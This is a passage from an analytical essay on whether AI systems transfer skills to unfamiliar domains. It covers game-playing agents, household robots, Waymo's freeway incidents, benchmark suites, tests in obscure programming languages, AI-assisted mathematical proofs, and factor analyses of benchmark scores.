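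"A Generalist Agent" tested transfer by removing four tasks from Gato's training data. The researchers had hoped that Gato could learn a new task from a demonstration in its prompt, but its memory of 1,024 tokens was too short. Instead, they further trained a smaller version of the network on demonstrations of each task. They compared networks previously trained on all the other data, on data from the same collection as the task, on text and images only, or on nothing.

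| Held-out task | Effect of the earlier training |
|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | All the data helped most; text and images alone did not help |
| Assembling parts with a simulated robot arm | All the data helped most; text and images alone did harm |
| Collecting apples in a simulated 3D world | Data from the same collection was enough; text and images alone also helped |
| Boxing on Atari | None of it helped; the network that started from scratch did best |

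The researchers suspect that earlier training didn't help with boxing because the game looks so different from the rest of the data. Gato had trained on other tasks from the same collections as all four of these, so even these were new tasks in known domains.

Like training studies in people, these tests measure how much prior training helps with learning a new task. The benefit can be large when the tasks are similar. Gato's robot training data showed only red blocks stacked on blue ones. After 500 demonstrations of stacking blue on green, which took less than three hours to record, Gato succeeded 60% of the time. A network trained only on the new demonstrations succeeded once in 200 attempts.

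### Training on games from a generator

Training on a long list of tasks is one way to make an agent broad. Another is to have a program generate new tasks endlessly, so that the agent cannot memorize them. OpenAI's Procgen benchmark (2020) generates levels this way for 16 simple games. Agents trained on few levels did much worse on levels they had not seen, and in many of the games they needed as many as 10,000 training levels before the gap closed. That is a lot of training for a modest kind of generalization, since a new level is still part of a known task.

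DeepMind's XLand (2021) generated whole games by building small 3D worlds, filling them with objects, and giving each player a goal, such as staying near a certain object or out of an opponent's sight. After training on about 700,000 of these games, agents could take part in hand-written games kept out of training, including versions of hide-and-seek and capture the flag. The agents received their goal as part of their input, so they did not have to discover it as players of the ARC games do.

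DeepMind's AdA (2023), short for "adaptive agent", had to discover some of its games' rules by trial and error, such as which two objects combined into a third. It played each new game several times with fixed weights, so it could improve only by remembering what had happened. On held-out games it adapted within minutes, about as quickly as human players.

AdA is therefore a better example of transfer than Gato, because it is a single trained agent that learns new games from very little experience. It learns quickly because of a huge amount of earlier training. Its developers had designed the game generator, and the individual games, though new, all used the same kinds of object and rule.

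### Games the agent has not seen

Newer game agents start from foundation models, which bring in knowledge from well beyond the games. Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 is a Gemini model trained further on 3D games, which it plays by looking at the screen and using a keyboard and mouse. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes tests in ten of its training environments and in two games left out of training, Minecraft and the Viking survival game ASKA.

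In the familiar environments, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor, SIMA 1, and came close to experienced human players. In the two new games, it beat SIMA 1 by more than 10 percentage points. In Minecraft, it completed tasks in 26 of 50 categories, while SIMA 1 managed only two kinds of task, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider. The team says SIMA 2 is still far from perfect in games it has not seen.

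First-time human players succeeded on about 19% of a sample of the Minecraft tasks and 32% of those in ASKA. The SIMA Team concludes that the agent's first attempts are approaching those of a new player. But the team counted only people's first attempts, because players learned the controls and layout within two or three tasks. A comparison after an hour of practice could look very different. SIMA 2 can also improve with practice in ASKA, using Gemini to set tasks and score its attempts, but this takes repeated rounds of training.

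Minecraft is hardly new to SIMA 2, because its underlying Gemini model was trained on a great deal of text about the game. The team chose it partly to see whether SIMA 2 could use that knowledge. ASKA is a stronger test of transfer because it came out only in June 2024, though it involves gathering, crafting and fighting, like many of the training games.

Knowledge from text was not enough by itself. Without training on games, Gemini Flash-Lite succeeded on only 3.2% of tasks in the familiar environments, and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%. The extra training also lowered SIMA 2's score by 15% on a set of competition mathematics problems and by 20% on a set of difficult science questions, relative to the original model. The team considers these losses minor, but the agent still lost some breadth in math and science as it gained breadth in games.

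Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026) trained NitroGen, a model from NVIDIA and several universities, on 40,000 hours of video covering more than 1,000 games. The players in these videos display their controller on the screen, so a program could work out which buttons they pressed. To test transfer, the researchers trained the model without one game, then gave it some practice on that game and compared it with a network trained only on that practice.

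They did this with two games. The earlier training raised the rate of completed tasks by an average of 10% in a game seen from above with randomly generated levels, and by 25% in a 3D action role-playing game. These are relative gains, so a 25% gain would raise a success rate of 40% to 50%. With 30 hours of practice data, the gains in the 3D game depended on the type of task:

| Type of task | Relative gain from earlier training |
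|---|---|
| Combat | 52% |
| Navigation | 25% |
| Mechanics specific to that game | 5% |

The 5% figure is more informative about transfer than the "up to 52%" in the paper's summary. Combat and navigation are much the same in many action games, and action games make up a large part of the training videos. The model gained very little on the parts of the game that were really new. Studies of training in people found the same pattern.

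### Homes the robot has not seen

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, tests its robots in homes they have never entered, much as in Wozniak's coffee test. For *π0.5*, Black, Brown and colleagues (2025) trained a model with about 400 hours of data from mobile robots doing housework in about 100 homes. This data made up only 2.4% of the examples in the first stage of training. The rest came from other robots, images and text on the web, and descriptions of the steps in a job.

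They then had robots put dishes in the sink, clothes in a laundry basket and items in a drawer in three real homes that were not in the training data. The robots succeeded consistently, though not always on the first try. In mock homes, the researchers also varied the number of places in the training data from 3 to 104. Performance generally rose with the number of places. With 104, the model did about as well as one trained in the test homes, so at this level of skill there was little to gain from training in the test homes.

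Procgen's agents needed up to 10,000 levels to close a similar gap. Homes and game levels aren't comparable, but the other data probably account for much of the difference. When Black and colleagues left these data out, performance was significantly worse, even for a model trained in the test homes.

Physical Intelligence's π0.5 did familiar tasks, and the company says its goal was to generalize to new settings rather than accomplish new skills. The company's *π0.7* (2026) reports that the successor model can do some tasks that never appeared in its training data, such as using unfamiliar kitchen appliances, by recombining skills from other tasks. The model also folded laundry with a robot for which the company had no laundry-folding data.

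The company calls these "the first signs of compositional generalization". Using a new appliance is a new task, which goes beyond what π0.5 attempted. But the company's engineers were already familiar with kitchens and laundry and chose the skills that the model could recombine, so this is transfer only within housework.

### Familiar miles and rare cases

Waymo's driverless cars have had far more real-world use than any of these robots. *Fortune*'s November 2026 article *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* describes the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June. Waymo found that its cars had been in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. This is strong evidence of average skill in a system that does one job.

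On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. According to Technopolis News' *California orders Waymo to halt freeway rides nationwide* (2026), three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101, and another incident had involved highway patrol vehicles. The department called the repeated entries into construction zones an imminent hazard to public safety. Waymo then paused its freeway rides in the rest of the country too. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) reports that it had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas.

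Waymo says nobody was hurt. The two findings do not conflict. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a car meets such a closure once in 100,000 miles, enters one in ten of them, and injures someone in one entry out of a hundred. In 270 million miles it would meet 2,700 closures and enter 270, but cause only about three injury crashes. A car could therefore fail at a tenth of closures with almost no effect on its overall safety record.

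The average is what matters to a passenger as long as the roads stay the same, since it already counts rare cases as often as they occur. But if the cars move to a road where closures are a hundred times as common, the same weakness would cause a hundred times as many injuries per mile. The average can also miss a very severe kind of accident that has not happened yet, such as a car hitting a road crew at freeway speed.

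Waymo's engineers also knew about the problem with closures already, since similar incidents had happened in May and the company had taken steps to correct it. Each closure has a different arrangement of cones, signs and workers, but handling it takes only what Chollet calls local generalization. People sometimes drive into closed lanes too, and without a rate for human drivers, we can't conclude from the incidents that Waymo's cars are worse at this than people. The restriction will stay in place until Waymo demonstrates an effective correction, which more safe miles on ordinary streets would not do.

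## How do language models fare under each notion?

The leading language models attempt almost any task that someone can put into words or files, whereas a driverless car does a single job. Researchers measure this breadth with benchmark suites that cover whole fields of work, and the results depend heavily on which tasks each suite includes.

### What the broad suites list

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests language models, publishes a composite score called the Intelligence Index. The company's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes nine tests of knowledge work, coding, science and general knowledge. According to Raschka's *AA Intelligence Index*, each category counts for a quarter of the score.

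The list of tests changes often. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Opus 5 led version 4.1.1 in August 2026 with a score of 63. That version included a banking test that is not among the nine tests in version 5, so the 63 can't be compared with a score from December.

GDPval, which OpenAI published in 2025, covers jobs instead of subjects. Epoch AI counts 1,320 tasks from 44 well-paid, mostly digital occupations in the sectors that contribute most to American GDP. Each task requires a real work product, such as a spreadsheet or a presentation, and takes an expert about seven hours on average. Another expert compares the model's product with a human professional's without knowing which is which. In the benchmark's updated results, the best model won or tied about 74% of these comparisons.

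Artificial Analysis runs its own version of GDPval and rates models the way chess players are rated. It puts Claude Opus 5.5 first with 1,866, and the next two models are 9 and 10 points behind. On the usual chess scale, a 10-point lead means winning only about 51% of comparisons.

The Remote Labor Index is a much harder suite of paid work. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes 240 real freelance projects in 23 domains, which took professionals more than 6,000 hours, or about 25 hours each. The projects include 3D modelling, architecture, video, audio and web apps, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The automation rate is the share of projects where human evaluators judge the AI's work at least as good as a paid professional's. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* reports that the best automation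 rate rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in eight months. Claude Fable 5 achieved the 16.1% rate in 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

Models that often match experts on GDPval still failed about five out of six freelance projects. Neither GDPval nor the freelance suite contains domains that are new to the developers, so the low score reflects a gap in breadth and is not evidence about transfer. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the tasks in both suites are well defined and fairly self-contained, so even mastering them would not mean that AI could do the whole job.

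The breadth of language models seems to grow evenly. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026) draws on more than 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI performance on over 6,000 job tasks. AI mostly improved gradually across many tasks and seldom jumped on a narrow set. We would expect this pattern if the tasks share skills, rather than if developers prepared for them one at a time. But the study included only text-based tasks that language models could plausibly do, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of work.

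### Holding out whole kinds of task

In 2021, two teams tested whether language models could do types of task that had been left out of part of their training. In *Finetuned Language Models Are Zero-Shot Learners*, Wei, Bosma and colleagues (2021) took a 137-billion-parameter model already trained on a large body of text and trained it further to follow written instructions (instruction tuning). They sorted 62 datasets into 12 clusters, such as translation, sentiment and natural language inference (judging whether one sentence follows from another). To test the model on inference, they tuned it only on other clusters, and also left out paraphrase detection because it is so similar.

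The instruction-tuned model FLAN beat GPT-3 on 20 of 25 datasets when neither was given worked examples. *Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (Sanh, Webson and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar result for T0, which is one sixteenth the size of GPT-3. T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 datasets from kinds of task it was not tuned on.

These results show less transfer than they seem to. Instruction tuning helped FLAN little on tasks that already amounted to completing a sentence, which suggests that the tuning mainly taught the model to treat a prompt as an instruction. The held-out clusters were also new only to the tuning, since the model's original training text contained many examples of one sentence following from another, and the researchers knew the held-out tasks well.

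### Changed rules and a new language

Researchers can also make a familiar task new by changing one of its rules. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 and other models on eleven tasks and an altered version of each. The altered tasks included adding in base 9 and working with a version of Python that counts list positions from 1 instead of 0. In ordinary arithmetic 35 + 46 is 81, but in base 9 it is 82, because a column carries at nine instead of ten. Someone who knows the procedure for adding columns needs to change only one step, but someone who has memorized sums in base 10 has to learn new ones.

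The researchers used simpler questions to check that the models understood the changed rules. The models did better than guessing on the altered tasks, but substantially and consistently worse than on the originals. They evidently had something like a general procedure, but much of their skill depended on the usual conditions. A current model that can run code could avoid the base 9 difficulty by writing a short program.

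Learning a language is a bigger step. *A Benchmark for Learning to Translate a New Language from One Grammar Book* (Tanzer, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023) tested models on Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea that has fewer than 200 speakers and barely appears on the web. The models received passages from a linguist's grammar of Kalamang, a word list and some translated sentences, and one of the researchers studied the same materials for comparison. On a scale of 0 to 100 that measures how closely the letters match a reference translation, the best model scored 44.7 when translating into English and 45.8 into Kalamang, while the person scored 51.6 and 57.0. In 2024 Google reported that Gemini 1.5, which could take in the whole book at once, translated into Kalamang about as well as the person.

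In *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language from One Grammar Book?*, Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024) then tested which parts of the book had helped. They found that almost all the improvement came from its translated example sentences, and hardly any from its explanations of grammar. The models did learn to translate a language they had almost never seen, which is real transfer from little experience. But they made little use of stated rules when translating, whereas a linguist can learn from those too.

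### Programming in languages that almost nobody uses

Obscure programming languages make a cleaner test, because researchers can set the same problem in a familiar language and check every answer by running it. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma and Chopra, 2026) uses five deliberately strange languages. Brainfuck has only eight commands, which move along a strip of memory and change its contents. Befunge-98 programs run in several directions across a grid, Whitespace programs consist of spaces, tabs and line breaks, Shakespeare programs look like plays, and Unlambda builds everything from a few basic functions. Sharma and Chopra counted 684,596 public GitHub repositories labelled Python, but only 2,028 for Brainfuck and 11 for Shakespeare.

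The strongest models solved all 80 problems in Python. In the obscure languages, with the documentation in the prompt, no model solved more than 11.2%, and all the problems they solved were among the easiest. Providing three solved examples raised the average score by less than a percentage point.

*Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (Sharma, Thorat and Chopra, 2026) repeated the test three months later on four of the languages, with models working as agents. An agent kept its files from one problem to the next, could run its programs any number of times, and could submit up to three solutions per problem to hidden tests. The table shows how much this helped GPT-5.4.

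| Language | Up to five tries with error messages | Agent with its own files and unlimited test runs |
|---|---|---|
| Brainfuck | 6.2% | 98.8% |
| Befunge-98 | 11.2% | 100% |
| Whitespace | 0% | 100% |
| Shakespeare | 2.5% | 100% |

The low scores therefore correctly measured what the model could do in a few tries, though they were poor evidence of what it could learn. In the transfer formula, the agents had a much larger $n$, but the extra experience did not help every model equally. Kimi K2.5 averaged only 11.3% as an agent, although it was within four points of GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 on the familiar tasks of SWE-bench Verified.

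The strongest agents often avoided writing directly in the strange language. On one Brainfuck problem, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 1,884-byte program by hand, which failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed. In Python it could name memory locations and reuse code that worked, instead of keeping track of everything itself. When Sharma and colleagues banned this method, Opus solved 27 Brainfuck problems instead of 64, and GPT-5.4 solved 29 instead of 79.

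Without being told to, the agents worked in a domain they knew and built a reliable translation into the one they didn't. This resembles the mapping between domains that a commenter proposed as a measure of Yudkowsky's "cross-domain" intelligence. Weaker agents gained almost nothing from a written description of the method. A library of helper code, based mostly on what Opus had written, raised Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 12 solved Brainfuck problems to 64, so Sonnet could use a mapping that another model had made. Claude Haiku 4.5 stayed at 7 even with the library.

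By mid-2026 the best agent had closed this gap. But the languages are rare, not unseen, and the problems are standard exercises such as sorting numbers. The agents transferred algorithms they already knew into an unfamiliar notation. A harder test would use a language invented after a model's training and problems that don't reduce to textbook exercises.

### Proofs of open problems

Open problems offer the best protection against contamination because no solution exists to leak. Language models began solving well-known ones in May 2026, when OpenAI announced a result on the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a question about points in the plane. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, in September and released hundreds of results at once in October.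 Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, cites reporting that most of the October results came from a single prompt.

The Riemann hypothesis followed on 20 November. It is the conjecture that all the zeros of a certain function, apart from an easily described set, lie on one line in the complex plane, which limits how unevenly the prime numbers are spread. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude. He released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

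*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) explains that the statement of the hypothesis was already in Mathlib, a shared library of formal mathematics, where experts had vetted it. Two separate tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly this statement, and several independent programs checked the proof.

This was far outside expectations. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that another of the Clay Mathematics Institute's seven Millennium problems, each with a million-dollar prize, would be solved by the end of the year.

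These proofs answer new questions in a familiar domain, by the levels of novelty used for the chess program. No one knew the answers beforehand, which is not true of any rebuilt benchmark. But mathematics is one of the domains that AI companies know best, and it already had a vast literature, settled definitions and a formal language. One mathematician whom Torres cites thinks the proof draws on most of the number theory of the past 50 years.

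A problem can be hard without being unfamiliar. The Riemann hypothesis was extremely hard, but people had written about it for 167 years. The games of ARC-AGI-3 were easy for people but came without any instructions. Proving the hypothesis shows depth of ability and rules out the idea that models only repeat stored answers, but it doesn't show how a model would do in a field without a literature. A person who proved it would probably learn other things quickly too, but that inference relies on the correlations among human abilities.

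Those who see the proofs as evidence of transfer can reply that the number of new ideas in a proof matters more than its field. Williams quotes Tao's remark in March that mathematicians prize such problems partly because solving them should require a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If the proof contains either, it is an example of transfer across a wide distance within mathematics. Nobody can yet say whether it does, because the proof is so long and rough. An earlier AI proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, may be easier to judge. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that human experts have already unpacked it.

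The Riemann proof also had a human contributor. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge says he steered the work from an easier version of the question to one in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He also says Claude made an essential suggestion near the end. Some of the skill in choosing a promising direction may therefore have been his. The October results are better evidence of what a model can do alone, though on less famous problems.

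### The argument from coverage

A defender of breadth can now make a stronger case than the one from compression. If training data cover nearly every domain that people care about, little useful work falls outside $K$, the set of domains that a system or its developers have met, so the share $p$ of work in new domains is close to zero. A system that does well only in known domains, like system A in the earlier comparison, would then be a better choice than one with lower scores and better transfer.

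The Remote Labor Index complicates this argument. Architecture, video editing and 3D modelling all have large literatures, but the best agent failed most of the index's projects. A model can be trained on a thousand guides to 3D modelling without having practised it, so a domain can be in $K$ while the system's score there stays low. Coverage has to include experience of doing the work, which nobody has recorded for many jobs.

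Some domains also don't appear in any public data. Sharma and colleagues mention companies' private programming languages, configuration files and tool conventions. Each is small, but most workplaces have something similar, so $p$ may be larger than an estimate based on a list of occupations.

A weaker form of the argument works better. Wide coverage may not make transfer unnecessary, but it makes transfer easier, because new domains often combine old ones. An agent that knew Python and basic algorithms needed only the rules of Brainfuck and some practice to do well in it. People with a broad education have the same advantage. If this is right, models should do worst in domains that share little with anything written down. Kalamang is only a mild test of that, because it has nouns, verbs and sentences like other languages.

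### What a checker adds

A different explanation of the same results is that models succeed where a program can check the work. Suppose a proof has 1,000 steps and a model gets each one right 99% of the time. Without any checking, the chance that the whole proof is correct is

$$0.99^{1000} \approx 0.00004,$$

or about one in 23,000. If a checker catches every wrong step and the model gets one more try at it, the chance of getting past each step rises to 0.9999 and the chance of a correct proof to about 90%. The model is no better at reasoning in the second case. Lean does this for mathematics and an interpreter does something similar for code, though it only finds errors that show up when a program runs. Real errors are not independent, as the calculation assumes, and a model may repeat the same mistake.

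Checkers also help during training, since developers can use them to reward a model automatically for every correct answer. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between AI performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. They write that most evaluations of whether AI could automate AI research use tasks whose success is easy to verify. In their own project, frontier agents carried out open-ended AI research and wrote papers about it, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers. Williams raises the similar possibility that models could solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

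This is only one early result, and Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat the test with better models. The lack of an automatic check also doesn't explain the GDPval results, where models win or tie most comparisons even though no program checks the slide decks and compliance reports. The Remote Labor Index relies on human judges too, and its top score rose more than sixfold in eight months. Models are improving at work that only people can judge, though from a much lower level in the longer projects. GDPval tasks come with a clear brief, while a researcher has to decide which question is worth asking and when the evidence is good enough. Those decisions may be a bigger obstacle than the lack of an automatic check.

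Sorting the results by both coverage and checking helps to separate the two explanations.

| | A program can check the work | Only people can judge the work |
|---|---|---|
| Widely covered in training data | Python exercises, 100%; proofs of open problems | GDPval, 74% wins or ties; AI research papers, rejected |
| Thinly covered | Four obscure programming languages, 99.7% for the best agent | Kalamang translation, near the human learner in one direction |

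An interpreter and enough practice made up for the lack of examples in the obscure languages, so coverage isn't the only factor. Checking isn't either, since GDPval scores would then be low. The results fit a combination, in which a model needs either a good deal of relevant experience or a reliable way to find its own mistakes, and does best with both.

The bottom right cell is the most informative about transfer but has the least evidence. Even the Kalamang test came with sentence pairs to imitate and a reference translation to score against. A model entering a new field of science would have neither, and for a while nobody would know what a good answer looked like.

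## Do high scores on known tasks predict success on new ones?

If high scores on known tasks reliably predicted high scores on new ones, the choice between breadth and transfer would matter little. Evaluators could measure breadth, which is easier to measure, and infer transfer from it. Psychologists can do roughly this with people, because people's scores on very different mental tests are correlated. Language models' scores are even more strongly correlated across tests, but this may not hold in a domain that no benchmark covers.

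### Four models and one number

Researchers study these patterns with factor analysis, a method for finding a few numbers per model that reproduce most of a table of scores. The scores in this table are invented percentages.

| | Mathematics | Coding | Law | Medicine | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model W | 40 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 40 |
| Model X | 40 | 50 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| Model Y | 50 | 60 | 70 | 60 | 60 |
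| Model Z | 70 | 80 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| Average | 50 | 60 | 60 | 50 | 55 |

Coding and law are the easier benchmarks, with average scores five points above the overall average of 55. Mathematics and medicine are five points below it. Adding these differences to a model's average gives a prediction for each of its scores. Model Z averages 70, so its predicted mathematics score is 65, but its actual score is 70. All sixteen predictions are off by five points.

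The squared differences between the scores and their benchmark averages add up to 2,400, and the squared prediction errors add up to 400. One number per model therefore accounts for 2,000 / 2,400, or 83%, of the variance. A second dimension accounts for the other 17%. W and Z do better than predicted in mathematics and coding and worse in law and medicine, while X and Y do the opposite.

Some researchers use principal component analysis, which summarizes all the variation in the scores. Strict factor analysis first excludes variation specific to a single benchmark, so percentages from the two methods are only roughly comparable.

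### How much one dimension explains

*Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), the first study of this kind on language models, found three factors rather than a single dominant dimension. The researchers interpreted them as comprehension, reasoning and language modelling (predicting the next piece of text). Together they explained 82% of the variance. The statistical model fitted the data poorly, as the researchers had expected with only 29 language models, but a second method better suited to small samples produced much the same three factors. Models trained to follow instructions tended to score higher on reasoning and lower on language modelling, so a change that helps one ability may harm another.

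Studies with more models did find one dominant dimension. They include *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024), *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026). Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* reports a similar result from a longer list of benchmarks.

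| | Models | Benchmarks | Variance on the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33% |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | 65.6% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Epoch AI | | Up to 39 | About half |

In people, the general factor usually explains 40 to 50% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73 between their tests, compared with 0.45 to 0.50 between tests given to people. Part of the difference comes from test length, since longer tests give more reliable scores. Among their six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63.

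Similarity among the tests probably explains some of the rest. One dimension explained 66% to 80% of the variance in the three studies with 8 to 12 benchmarks, but about half in Epoch AI's longer list. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* interprets its 75% partly as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing. Ilić and Gignac included no spatial problems in their twelve tests and rated their measures of fluid reasoning as "at best, acceptable". They therefore left open whether their general factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, which is close to asking whether it reflects transfer or breadth.

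### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) turns the dominant dimension into a single score for each model, and Epoch AI compares it to an IQ test. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the idea behind it, which is to place models and benchmarks on one scale. In general terms, the expected score of a model $m$ on a benchmark $b$ is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_b (C_m - D_b)}},$$

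where $C_m$ is the model's index, $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a_b$ is how sharply scores rise with the index. The scale is arbitrary, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because benchmarks overlap in the models they have tested, researchers can compare models that never took the same test.

Each model's index predicts its individual scores well. Epoch AI also found a weak second dimension, of borderline statistical significance. Models that scored high on it did relatively better on tests in which they act as agents, such as operating a computer, and relatively worse on vision and very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models on this dimension were all Anthropic's, and the five lowest were all OpenAI's.

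Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) found in May that Claude's advantage in software had persisted, but that the mathematics scores of Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 were within a point of their general index, a smaller gap than earlier Claude models had. An uneven profile may therefore reflect a developer's current priorities more than any lasting limit on its models.

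### Forecasts that need a trial run

Correlations between benchmarks appear to give strong support for using breadth as a proxy for transfer. Epoch AI reports a median rank correlation of 0.68 between benchmarks from different categories, such as mathematics and coding, and 0.79 within a category. If every pair of tests correlated at 0.68, the formula used for human test batteries would give a correlation of 0.98 between the total scores of two batteries of 20 tests each, even with no test in common.

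Ruan and colleagues had some success predicting how well GPT-4 would do as an agent, using its scores on simpler benchmarks and data from models weaker than GPT-3.5. Agent tasks take many steps and differ a good deal from exam questions, so their result is evidence that ability carries over from one kind of test to another.

But the researchers needed the weaker models' scores on the agent tasks to work out how those scores relate to scores on the simpler tasks. The ECI has the same limitation, because a new benchmark has no difficulty value, $D_b$, until several models have taken it. Suppose a model has an index of 160 and a new benchmark has a slope of 0.2. The model's expected score is 88% if the benchmark's difficulty turns out to be 150, but 12% if it is 170. The index can suggest which of two models will do better on the new test, but not whether either will do well.

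That is often enough to choose between two models for unfamiliar work. But anyone deciding whether to let a model do the work unsupervised needs to know how well it will perform, and the index can't replace a trial for that.

### Rating a task before anyone tries it

ADeLe (annotated demand levels) is an attempt to forecast a model's results on a task without first running the model on it. It develops Hernández-Orallo's proposal to measure abilities. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) wrote 18 rubrics, each for one kind of demand, such as logical reasoning, attention or knowledge of a subject. A language model used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on every demand, from 0 to 5 or above.

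A model's ability on each scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success. For example, a question about where someone will look for a marble that another person has secretly moved might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for arithmetic. A model with an ability of 2 at understanding other minds will probably get the question wrong, however good its arithmetic is.

To test how well the ratings predict results, the researchers trained a forecasting program on 15 models' successes and failures. They judged it by AUROC, which is the chance that, given one question a model got right and one it got wrong, the program rated the first as the more likely success. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect forecasts score 1.

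| | New questions from the same tasks | Whole tasks left out | Whole benchmarks left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for 15 models | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.83 |
| o1 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| Rival forecaster, a language model trained on the question text | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

As the tests get less familiar, forecasts based on the ratings lose less accuracy than forecasts based on the text of the questions, though forecasts for o1, a reasoning model, get much worse. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to their data, because the 20 benchmarks cover the possible combinations of demands unevenly and few of the questions were hard enough to challenge the strongest models. They expect wider coverage to restore the accuracy. That would help with new tasks that combine familiar demands, but not with tasks that make a demand missing from the 18 scales, such as navigation.

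The left-out benchmarks were also new only to the forecasting program. They already existed, so the language models may have been trained on similar questions. The experiment therefore measures how well researchers can predict a model's results on material they have not yet tested it on, which is easier than predicting transfer as defined here. One rubric rates how unusual a question is, which partly accounts for familiarity.

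*Nature* has since published a version of the study. Microsoft's *ADeLe* reports that the method predicts performance on new tasks with about 88% accuracy for models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B. This figure is probably the AUROC for new questions from the same tasks, which was 0.88 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for the Llama model in the 2025 version. If so, it is not the percentage of predictions that were correct, and it does not measure how well the method predicts performance on unfamiliar tasks.

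### Why scores rise together

Benchmark scores could be correlated simply because newer models are better at everything. Suppose that W, X, Y and Z in the invented table came out in 2023, 2024, 2025 and 2026. Their averages rise by exactly ten points a year, so the release date predicts them perfectly. Across the four models, mathematics and law correlate at 0.67. After we subtract the yearly trend from both, the correlation is −1, because models that score above the trend in mathematics score below it in law.

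*One Capability or Many?* (2026) makes this adjustment on real benchmarks to see how much of the general factor is a shared trend over time. The adjustment also removes real progress, because later models have better data and training methods. Epoch AI warns that its correlations depend on the range of dates. METR's Time Horizons, which measures how long a task models can complete, has scores from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. Models that far apart would rank the same way on almost any test, but the ranking of models released within a few months of each other may differ from test to test.

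A correlation that survives the adjustment still has two possible explanations, which Epoch AI calls the "deep" and "contingent" worlds. In the deep world, models have one underlying ability, and developers who improve it improve everything. In the contingent world, each skill takes separate work, but customers want all of them and large companies can afford to provide them. The scores would look much the same in both worlds, but in the contingent world, success on thirty benchmarks would not help predict success on a thirty-first that developers have not worked on.

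Epoch AI regards the Claude dimension as slight evidence for the contingent world, and the heavy spending on specialized training data as stronger evidence. Results on obscure programming languages also support it, because Kimi K2.5 nearly matched GPT-5.4 on familiar programming tasks but fell far behind in the obscure languages. However, GPT-5.4 had probably not had much practice in those languages either, so at least some of its general skill carried over.

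### What the benchmarks leave out

Researchers can analyse only tasks that somebody has turned into a benchmark, and a task is much more likely to become one if it is easy to score. The ECI needs scores between 0 and 1, so it leaves out tests like WebDev Arena that rank models against each other. Epoch AI also notes that a test barely distinguishes one model from another when every model scores near zero. ARC-AGI-3 was such a test in spring 2026, so adding it to a factor analysis would hardly have changed the result, even though it had exposed a large weakness in every model.

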